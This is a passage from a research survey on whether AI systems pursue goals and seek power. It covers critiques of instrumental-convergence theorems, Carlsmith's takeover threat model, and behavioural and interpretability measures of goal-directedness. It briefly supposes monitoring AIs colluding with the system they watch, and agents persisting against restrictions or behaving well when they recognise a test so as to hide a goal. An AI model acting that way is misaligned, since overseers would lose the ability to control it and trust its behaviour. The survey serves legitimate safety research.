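Thorstad's main objection to the theorems is that they don't explain why an AI would try to disempower humanity. If an AI is already trying, a tendency to avoid shutdown explains why people might not be able to stop it. Turner and colleagues conjectured that optimal agents would also gather resources, leaving less for others, but acknowledged that nobody yet formally understood whether or when seeking power in their sense disempowers anyone else. Thorstad also cites Dmitri Gallow, who agrees that superintelligent agents may tend to keep their options open but argues that disempowering humans could close off options, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

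The result also depends on how many states are on each side. Thorstad imagines replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like counting sheep. If the robot at the junction could count sheep in nine different ways after turning left, there would be twelve final states, and turning left would be optimal for nine twelfths of the reward orders. The same theorem would then imply that most robots turn left and stay in Dreamland.

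One could answer that any sensible robot would regard all nine ways of counting sheep as much the same. Thorstad finds this reasonable, but it means giving up the assumption that every arrangement of rewards counts equally, and the original conclusion about shutdown relied on that assumption. Ngo found the same difficulty in 2019, since coherence theorems don't determine which differences between outcomes matter.

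Counting rearrangements is also little help in predicting what any particular agent will do. If an agent values being off at 3 and everything else at 2 or less, it will switch itself off, no matter how many other agents would not. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* makes a similar point with a comparison from Garfinkel. Most arrangements of car parts don't form a working car, but this is no reason to think that a car from a factory won't work. The count matters only insofar as developers can't control which goals training produces, and Carlsmith regards how much control they have as an open empirical question.

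Thorstad mentions, but does not pursue, the further objection that many arguments that AI systems will seek power because it is useful assume these systems are well modelled as having goals and optimising them, often by maximising something like expected utility. He cites Bales (2025) for the view that this may not be obvious. The objection is most serious for the theorem about optimal policies. Carlsmith's conditions require only that some outcome matters to the system and that planning drives what it does. But when weighing incentives, he too assumes something like an expected-value calculation, though he says one could relax this assumption. A system with messy goals might not value success or dislike failure to any stable degree.

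### If taking over were easy

The best reply to Thorstad relies more on the AI's capabilities than on its goals. Carlsmith argues that if a superintelligent AI could take over the world very easily, in many different ways, the argument would need only a weak form of instrumental convergence. The AI would only have to see some extra value in being in control, because the risk of failure would hardly matter and it could avoid any methods it disliked.

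Carlsmith had already worried in 2021 that an AI might find ways around its scruples. Ngo and colleagues give the example of an AI that wants to be honest and also to make as much money as possible. If its concept of honesty differs slightly from ours, some of its ways of making money will probably seem honest to it but dishonest to us.

But this doesn't fully answer the example of the bank. Thorstad doesn't rob it because he cares about the people who would lose their money, not because he might get caught, so he wouldn't look for a robbery that felt less like a robbery. Similarly, an AI that cared enough about humans keeping control of their future would object to the result of a takeover, whichever method it used. Carlsmith's framework allows for this, since such an AI would place little value on a successful takeover.

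He also gives cases in which an AI might want power but not the power it could actually get. Someone might like to rule a flourishing kingdom, but not if they could win it only by destroying it with nuclear weapons. Someone who wants a paperclip and a week with their family won't spend a month conquering the world to make sure they get the paperclip. One can answer each case by imagining an AI so powerful that it gives up nothing by taking over, but then the argument assumes more about what the AI can do.

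Carlsmith thinks it disturbingly plausible, but not obvious, that the first superintelligent AI would have this kind of advantage, especially if progress were very fast. Many slightly weaker AIs would exist by then, and people could use them to improve security and watch the newest system. But this protection would depend on the weaker AIs' goals too. If they joined the system they were supposed to watch, or stopped working for humans, people could lose control even though no single AI could take it from them.

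## Behavioural experiments that measure goal-directedness

The power-seeking arguments describe what a system with certain goals would do, but they don't establish how goal-directed any existing system is. Researchers have since tried to measure goal-directedness from behaviour, first in small simulated worlds and then with language models.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, Matt MacDermott, James Fox and colleagues turned Dennett's intentional stance into a formula. They measure how goal-directed a decision is with respect to a utility function by how well we can predict the decision if we assume it optimises that function.

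In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a grid, and a piece of cheese is on the left or the right with equal probability. The mouse can see where the cheese is, and moves left or right. The utility function gives 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

To test the assumption, we need to know how a mouse with this goal would behave. If we assumed that it always made the best choice, we would have to conclude that a clumsy mouse doesn't want cheese at all. MacDermott and colleagues instead consider every level of success the mouse could have. For each level, they take the policy that achieves it while otherwise being as random as possible. Entropy is a measure of randomness, so they call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a single decision, these policies choose action a in situation s with probability

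P(a | s) = exp(β × u(a, s)) / [sum of exp(β × u(b, s)) over all available actions b].

Here u is the expected utility of an action, and β represents how reliably the mouse chooses the better one. If β is 0, the mouse chooses at random, and if β is very large, it almost always goes to the cheese. The score is then

MEG = the highest value, over all β, of the average of [log P(a | s) − log(1/n)],

where n is the number of available actions and the average is over what the mouse actually does. If there are several decisions, we add up the terms for each.

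Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best value of β is log 2, because it predicts exactly this behaviour. The average log probability is then 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50, compared with log 0.5 = −0.69 for a random guess. The mouse's MEG is the difference, −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions, and one that ignores the cheese scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

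MEG measures how well behaviour fits a utility function that someone must supply. If nobody knows which one to try, a computer can search a whole class of utility functions for the one that fits best. MEG therefore brings back utility functions as a way to measure goal-directedness, along with the problem Shah found with them. If the twitching robot twitches 1,000 times, each time to the left or right, it gets the maximum score of 1,000 × 0.69, or about 693, for a utility function that rewards exactly those twitches.

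MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting people define the utility function only over things other than the system's own actions, such as where the robot ends up. They mention penalising complicated functions, as Fernandez and Kosoy did, as an alternative. For the same reason, they see little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces. One would have to look at the text's effects instead.

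They tested MEG in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. A simulated agent starts in one top corner and tries to reach the other, while wind sometimes blows it towards a cliff along the top edge. In one experiment, the agent took some of its actions at random. Its MEG score for the actual reward fell from 2.4 when 10% of its actions were random to 0.2 at 50% and 0.008 at 90%. The score is low even at 10%, probably because the formula is based on a model in which mistakes that lose more reward are rarer, and a random step next to a cliff can lose a lot. Orseau and colleagues had assumed that agents make random mistakes of this kind.

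In the other experiment, the agent always took the best action, but the number of squares that counted as the goal varied.

| Squares in the goal | Score for the actual reward | Score for the best-fitting function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

A larger goal is easier to reach by accident, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it, which is why the scores in the middle column mostly fall. The scores in the right column stay high because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, and a function that rewarded only those squares predicted its path better than the actual reward did. The search doesn't always find the best function, which is probably why the function it found did worse than the actual reward when the goal was a single square.

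The score also depends on which situations a system encounters. Two policies that differ only in their first step can get very different scores if that step leads them to different parts of the grid. Calculating MEG requires running many policies in the same environment, which may be impractical outside small worlds like this one.

### Separating "cannot" from "does not try"

A mouse that reaches the cheese only 80% of the time may not want it very much or may have poor eyesight, and MEG gives the mouse the same score either way. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these explanations in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. Their co-authors included Shah, and Everitt had also worked on MEG.

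They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (full-capability result − random result).

The full-capability result is what a model would achieve on average if it used all its relevant abilities. A model that achieves this result scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0.

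The tasks involve blocks between 5 and 10 cm high, which the models move with text commands. In the simplest task, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of the blocks. It can measure each block any number of times, but the readings are typically off by about 10%, so it should take several and average them.

To estimate what a model could achieve, Everitt and colleagues recorded its errors on a separate task, working out the height of a single block. They then ran 10,000 simulations in which they added errors of this size to the true heights of all the blocks and picked the two that seemed tallest.

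With five blocks, two chosen at random make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the two tallest make one of 17.5 cm. Suppose one model can measure well enough to build towers of 17.4 cm, but it measures each block only once and builds towers of 16.8 cm. Its score is (16.8 − 15) / (17.4 − 15) = 0.75. Another model measures badly even when measuring is its only task, so the simulations predict towers of 16.2 cm, and it builds towers of that height. Its score is (16.2 − 15) / (16.2 − 15) = 1. The second model scores higher, although its towers are shorter, because they are as tall as its measuring ability allows.

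In another task, the model receives the heights and has to divide the blocks into two towers that are as equal in height as possible. In a third task, it also has to build the towers, while the environment replaces 20% of its moves with random ones and sometimes shows it an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. The last task combines all of this with measuring the blocks.

In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Most models didn't fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but seemed to fall slightly short on the two tasks that involved measuring. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the only task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should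 probably take more measurements, and then built poor towers without doing so. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building towers to order, but when it also had to decide which towers to build, it did no better than the other models.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model. This ranking also mostly matched how often the models rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but they remained far below what it could have achieved.

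Models may get worse as a conversation gets longer, but length alone doesn't explain the results. When Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the subtasks one by one in a single long conversation, the models generally did better than when they had to manage the whole task themselves. The logs also show that the models rarely misunderstood how the subtasks fitted together.

The method also assumes that a model uses more of its ability on a small task than on a large one. If a model underused its abilities equally on both, the method would underestimate them and give the model too high a score, so a low score is better evidence than a high one.

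A low score shows only that the model didn't pursue the goal in the prompt as well as it could have. Developers may train models to keep their answers short and finish quickly, and a model that measures each block only once may be pursuing that goal instead. Current models are far more capable than the eight in this study, so the method will stay relevant longer than the scores.

### Rajcic and Søgaard's objections

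Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard of the University of Copenhagen argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They say a score measures how well a formal model fits a system, rather than a property of the system itself.

They imagine MacDermott's mouse looking for cheese in a grid that contains none. No route is better than any other, so wandering at random pursues the cheese as well as anything else would. They conclude that, under the definition, every agent is goal-directed towards anything it can't affect.

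This is a fair objection to the definition in words, but the formula gives a different result. If all policies have the same expected utility, the only prediction the formula allows is that the mouse will move at random, so MEG is 0 whatever it does. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge this in a footnote, but reply that 0 is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. This seems harmless, since none of them counts as goal-directed. A bigger problem is that a mouse that desperately wants cheese also scores 0. MacDermott and colleagues accept that a system may have a goal even if their measure gives no evidence of it.

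Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine replacing the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. MEG is again 0 if the utility function depends only on whether the mouse ends up in the black hole. But if we search utility functions that also distinguish left from right, a mouse that always goes left may get a high score for wanting to be on the left. The objection succeeds here because the score depends on how we describe the situation, which MacDermott and colleagues list as a limitation of their measure.

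Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that estimating capability separately, as Everitt and colleagues do, might in theory solve the black hole problem. But Everitt and colleagues' formula gives no score in either case, because the actual, random and full-capability results are all the same and it divides zero by zero. Giving no score is better than giving a wrong one, but the measure works only where trying affects the result.

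It is harder to decide how finely to specify a goal. A tennis player may want to win the match, win it by a certain margin, or win it within an hour. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any piece of cheese, or just to stop being hungry. If there is only one piece in the grid, all three goals predict the same moves and get the same MEG. We could add a second piece to see whether the mouse will settle for it, but other descriptions of its goal would still fit, and we would need a new experiment to rule out each one.

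This also happened in practice, in CliffWorld. When the goal covered four squares, the search found a function that rewarded only the nearest ones, although the agent was following the best policy for all four. Everitt and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing the goal themselves and putting it in the prompt, but their method can't discover a goal that nobody thought of.

A second mouse makes the problem harder still. If the two are competing, one may move away from the cheese as a bluff, and we can predict this only if we know what it expects the other to do. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that the calculations soon become intractable, and that MEG avoids them only by assuming a single agent in an environment that doesn't respond strategically. AI agents that deal with people and with each other don't fit this assumption.

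Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a system would settle whether it is goal-directed. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier couldn't tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. However, the networks were very simple, and reading raw weights is only one way to examine a network. Rajcic and Søgaard recommend watching how agents behave in realistic simulations, though they accept that the existing measures may be useful if people are open about the assumptions behind them.

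### Long tasks and distant goals

The best-known measurements of AI agents measure how difficult a task they can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which it is expected to succeed half the time. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. The tasks mostly involve software. METR has each agent attempt every task six times, then fits a curve that relates success to human time. If the curve crosses 50% at tasks that take people two hours, the agent's time horizon is two hours.

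In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Agents do worse on tasks that require judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

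The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people differ from each other, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. Equal multiples of the time horizon also don't represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

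An agent can complete a week-long task without caring about anything that happens next week. The task's length is the time a person would need, and METR notes that agents are typically several times faster. More importantly, the agent may care only about finishing the task. METR's tasks can't rule this out because they are self-contained and never make the agent choose between doing the task well and achieving something later. Conversely, a system that struggles with ten-minute tasks might care about what happens over the next century but be bad at influencing it.

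A theorem in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* shows why it is hard to tell long-term goals from short-term ones by an agent's behaviour. If an agent can affect next week only through the state of things tomorrow, its MEG for tomorrow is at least as high as its MEG for next week. MacDermott and colleagues welcome this because we can find evidence of a long-term goal without waiting a week. But an agent that cares only about tomorrow can get the same score for tomorrow.

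Time horizons also don't distinguish inability from lack of effort. An agent that fails a ten-hour task may lack the ability, or it may have stopped checking its work, as the models did with the blocks. METR checks whether the agent cheated and whether it had enough computing budget, but doesn't estimate what the agent would have achieved with full effort.

Unwanted persistence is just as ambiguous. If a deployed agent keeps trying to get around a restriction after it should have stopped, it may want to finish the task, get a high rating or stay in operation, or it may be repeating a habit that training rewarded. We could cancel the task and see whether the agent carries on, much as Adams and Dickinson made the pellets worthless to their rats. If it stops, it probably wasn't acting out of habit, but it may still have wanted the finished task or the rating. It may also have recognised the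 test and stopped because doing so served a goal it is hiding. For reasons like this, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), which combines behavioural tests with probes of a model's internal states, treats good behaviour as an increasingly weak sign of good goals.

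## Evidence of world models and plan search inside trained networks

Because behaviour alone cannot settle many questions about goal-directedness, researchers have also looked inside networks for what the mechanistic and planning-based criteria require: a world model, a search through possible plans, and a represented objective. A network can have one of these without the others.

### A theorem about world models

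In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues proved that any agent that does well enough at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must contain a predictive model of its environment. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) warns that people use "world model" for many different things, including video generators and learned simulators. Richens and colleagues use the term more narrowly, to mean estimates, with a known margin of error, of how likely each action in each state is to lead to each possible next state.

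The assumed environment has finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, and the agent can see the whole state and get from any state to any other. The agent's goal is either a list of sub-goals to reach in order or a choice between several such lists. A maintenance robot, for instance, might either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. The number of sub-goals is the goal's depth, n. The agent doesn't have to be rational, but for every goal up to depth n, its probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability.

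The proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose a robot can press a button that opens a hatch 70% of the time, and we want to find this figure by watching the robot. We ask it to press the button ten times and let it choose between two goals: the hatch opens at most r times, or more than r times. We set up the task so that the robot's actions show which goal it chose. If r is 6, "more than 6" is the better choice, with a 65% chance of success. If r is 7, "at most 7" is better, with a 62% chance. A robot that chooses well will therefore switch when r reaches 7, so we can infer that the hatch opens about seven times in ten. Repeating this for every action and state gives us the whole model.

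If P is the true probability, the error in the estimate is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For a probability of 0.5 and an agent that always does as well as possible, goals of depth 51 are enough to reduce the error to 0.1. An agent that achieves only a quarter of the best possible success rate needs goals of depth 201 for the same accuracy. So even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if it can pursue very long sequences of sub-goals.

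Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to these agents. The procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals.

The theorem avoids the problem Shah found with utility functions, because a randomly twitching robot can't achieve many different goals on request and so doesn't meet the theorem's conditions.

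A second theorem covers myopic agents, which only have to get the right result from their next action. Even if such an agent always makes the best choice, nobody can work out the probabilities from its policy. The agent could have a world model but doesn't need one. This gives some support to the idea that keeping an AI's horizon short would also limit what it has to know.

The theorem establishes that a model exists, but Richens and colleagues say explicitly that it doesn't establish what the agent uses the model for. Suppose a lookup table lists the best action for every history and every goal. We could extract the same probabilities from the table by querying it with enough goals, even though it never predicts anything when it acts. The theorem is therefore evidence of a world model in an informational sense, but not of a search. It also provides no information about an agent's own objective,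 because someone supplies the goal each time.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to environments that the agent can only partly observe. It also shows that agents that can achieve a narrower range of goals still contain enough information to reconstruct the environment.

### Plans in a Sokoban network

The best evidence of search comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets in a grid of walls. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that had learned to play from rewards alone, with no built-in world model or search procedure. The network solved more puzzles when it had a few extra steps of computation before moving,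 which suggested that it might have learned to plan.

Bush and colleagues counted the network as planning if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them. They first looked for plans in the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a position. For each square, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts one fact from the activations. One kind predicted whether the player would later step onto the square, and from which direction. Another predicted whether the player would push a box off the square, and which way. Both did far better than probes given only the board, so the network had computed much of this information itself.

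The predictions, when displayed together, form paths that connect boxes to targets. Several paths grow at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some puzzles, the network first drew a direct route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. When Bush and colleagues made the player stand still for five steps, the plans became more accurate.

A probe can also detect information that the network doesn't use. To check for this, Bush and colleagues built puzzles with a short route and a long one, then changed the network's activations to represent "never" along the short route and the correct direction at the start of the long one. A trial succeeded if the network then solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they made changes of the same size along vectors from untrained probes.

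| Layer changed | Player takes long route | Same, untrained probe | Box takes long route | Same, untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is strong evidence that the network acts on its plans. The evidence that it evaluates them is weaker, since it is mostly examples of the network abandoning a bad route.

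Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out how a network of the same design builds its plans. The network stores several numbers for each square, and they found that many of these directly represent a future move, such as "a box will go right from here". They call each set of such numbers a path channel. Erasing the contents of the 59 path channels reduced the number of puzzles the network solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. Erasing only 37 path channels, chosen at random to match the number of other channels, still caused a drop of 41.3%.

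The network's weights extend a path one square at a time in the direction of movement, so they encode where a push will take a box, which is part of a world model. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values that travel back along the path and erase it, so the network can backtrack and try another path. If two routes for a box conflict, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other.

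Taufeeque and colleagues understood the mechanism well enough to improve it. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but after they strengthened its path-extending weights by a factor of 1.4, it solved a 40-by-40 puzzle. They found the same basic mechanisms in four other networks.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that agentic mesa-optimisers exist, and present this network as an example. The network searches, which settles, for at least one kind of network, the question Barnett and Hubinger had no evidence on in 2020. It is less clear whether it has the explicit objective that the 2019 definition requires. They argue that the path channels also work as a value function, because targets send positive values along a path and obstacles send negative ones. But training deducted 0.1 points for every step, and the channels don't represent this penalty. The network usually takes short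 routes only because they connect a box to a target sooner. Nothing in it resembles the line of code in the maze program that takes a route and returns its length. The network therefore contains a search process and part of a world model, but its objective is partly built into the way it searches.

### Rhymes chosen in advance

Language models write one token at a time, but researchers at Anthropic found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, it often chooses the second line's rhyme before starting that line, rather than improvising until the last word. When they gave it a first line that ended in "grab it", patterns of activation associated with "rabbit" and "habit" appeared at the line break.

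When the researchers suppressed the pattern for "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead and changed words in the middle to fit. They also inserted "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. The same change elsewhere in the couplet had no effect. However, they found planned words in only about half the poems they examined.

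*What's the plan?* (2026) divides implicit planning into forward planning, where the model represents a later word in advance, and backward planning, where that word influences the words leading up to it. It reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 open-weight models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters.

Other studies suggest that many models use such representations less than Haiku does. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could read the coming rhyme from activations at the line break in three families of models, and more easily in larger ones. Replacing those activations with ones from another couplet changed the rhyme in only one model, Gemma-3-27B. The others attended back to the rhyming word in the first line when producing the rhyme, so the information at the line break had almost no effect. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found that changing the rhyme representation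 at the end of the first line changed the final word of the couplet in Qwen-3 models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, but the words leading up to it did little to set up the new rhyme. The studies may disagree less than they appear to, because the end of the first line can include the rhyming word as well as the line break.

At its strongest, this evidence shows a model choosing a target and working towards it, which improvisation can't explain. It doesn't show the model predicting and comparing the outcomes of different second lines, so it isn't evidence of the kind of search the Sokoban network does. The target is also only one line away, and the evidence doesn't show whether the model has goals that extend beyond the poem.

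### GPT-OSS-20B in a grid world

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues looked for both a map and a plan in one language model. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to move to a goal square in grids from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15. The model received the whole grid as text, reasoned about it and chose one move at a time.

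The model made the best possible move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. On grids without inner walls it never made a bad move, while in full mazes it chose well only 66.6% of the time. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests the model was responding to the task and not to an accidental feature of the layout.

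In another test, the model had to fetch a key to get past a locked door, and it succeeded every time. Arghal and colleagues then removed the door but left the now useless key. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its bad moves took it closer to the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one passed a useless key, the model collected the key in 67.3% of runs. It also reached the goal slightly less often than in the same grids without a key (71.4% vs. 75.5%).

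Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress, as in many games, and that the prompt didn't fully suppress this association. If so, the model pursued the goal in the prompt most of the time but also had a weaker tendency to seek keys, which nobody had asked it to do. This looks more like Carlsmith's messy goal-directedness than the clean kind.

Probes were trained to identify what was in each square from the model's activations just before it started to reason. They were right about 70% of the time. They usually placed the player and the goal less than two squares from their true positions, even on the largest grids, but were poor at locating walls. On 11 by 11 grids, linear probes were 39.1% accurate, compared with 75.7% for a small neural network.

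Arghal and colleagues used these maps to separate bad decisions from bad information. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, an average of 57.9% would have been right on the decoded map. Such moves can still be goal-directed, as when a person walks towards where they wrongly believe the station to be. But some matches must be coincidences, since an open grid often has two good moves out of four. Overall, fewer of the model's moves fitted the decoded map (82.5%) than the real grid (about 87%), probably because the probes make mistakes.

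They also trained a decoder to predict the model's next ten moves from its activations all at once, so that it couldn't use one predicted move to guess the next. The decoder got the first move right 41.5% of the time using activations from before the model reasoned, and 66.5% using activations from afterwards. It was better at predicting five moves in a row with the earlier activations, getting all five right 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guesses. The accuracy of decoding the map also fell, from 75% before reasoning to 60% after it. Reasoning seems to replace a rough picture of the grid and the route with a clearer choice of the next move.

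The causal evidence is much weaker than for Sokoban. When Arghal and colleagues swapped in activations from a grid where the player or goal had moved, the model's choice changed only if they altered every layer at once, and only at the text of the grid or just before the answer. Altering a single layer where the probes had read the map did not change the choice. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a similar result for another agent. That agent's preferred action was easy to read from its activations, but no attempt to write in a different action worked reliably. The paper cautions that the representation could still matter, because the experiments tested only some ways of changing it.

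GPT-OSS-20B therefore has a rough map of its situation and some information about its route. This isn't a world model in Richens and colleagues' sense, because a map of where things are doesn't predict what an action will do. The decoder also doesn't show that the model compared several routes. The model represents the goal's location, but a model whose only task was to describe the grid would too.

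### Looking for the goal itself

In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera (2024) tried to infer goal-directedness itself from a network. They started by defining a policy as goal-directed if it is more likely to result from optimising a randomly chosen reward function than from choosing actions at random. In another version, they compared sparse reward functions, which give rewards in only a few states, with dense ones, because sparse rewards should favour policies that look further ahead.

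A classifier learns to distinguish policies from the two sources. If the sources were equally likely beforehand, and the classifier gives a policy probability p of coming from the more goal-directed one, the policy's score is p/(1 − p). For instance, a probability of 0.8 gives a score of 4.

To apply this to language models, Xu and Rivera trained copies of LLaMA-2-7B on maths problems. Some copies learned from every token of a solution, which stood in for dense rewards, and others from just one or ten random tokens, which stood in for sparse rewards. A classifier trained on the copies' activations could also rank copies that had learned from a different set of maths problems, rating those trained on one token as the most sparsely trained, then those trained on ten, then those trained on all.

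The classifier may be recognising how a model was trained rather than whether it has a goal. Learning from one token of a solution means receiving less correction, and there is no clear reason why that should make a model give more weight to distant outcomes. Xu and Rivera had a similar worry about their experiments with a simple taxi game, where a classifier might measure how much training a policy had received. In one test, they altered trained policies by replacing about half of the actions that left the taxi in place with moves. The classifiers rated the altered policies as more goal-directed than the originals. They call the taxi results inconclusive. The language-model result is evidence that training leaves a recognisable trace, but not of a world model, a search or an objective.

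*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) comes closer to finding a goal. It identifies about 250 attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information from earlier text to later text, that seem to guide the model's next step. In one experiment, two programming tasks had the same completed steps but different next steps. For example, both might load and sort a list, but then one would remove duplicates and the other would reverse the order. Replacing the information these heads read from one task description with what they read from the other made the model carry out the other task's next step about 94% of the time. This worked even when the two tasks used different programming languages.

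The experiment identifies a sub-goal representation that controls what the model does, which the grid-world study could not do. But the sub-goal comes from the prompt, and the heads pass on an instruction without scoring possible plans. The result is therefore evidence that the model represents an objective in the everyday sense of knowing what one is trying to do, but not that it has an objective function in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. It also doesn't show whether the model has a goal that didn't come from the prompt.

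Probes, like many behavioural tests, require someone to decide what to look for. Newer tools may help by describing a model's activations without a list of candidate goals. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a method for translating Claude's activations into ordinary text. The Next Web's *Anthropic built a tool that reads Claude’s unspoken thoughts* describes another tool, which picks out concepts that Claude is using but hasn't written down. This tool can name only concepts that correspond to a single word, so it may miss a plan that takes a phrase to describe. Anthropic acknowledges that well-practised behaviour can bypass the part of the model's processing that the tool reads.
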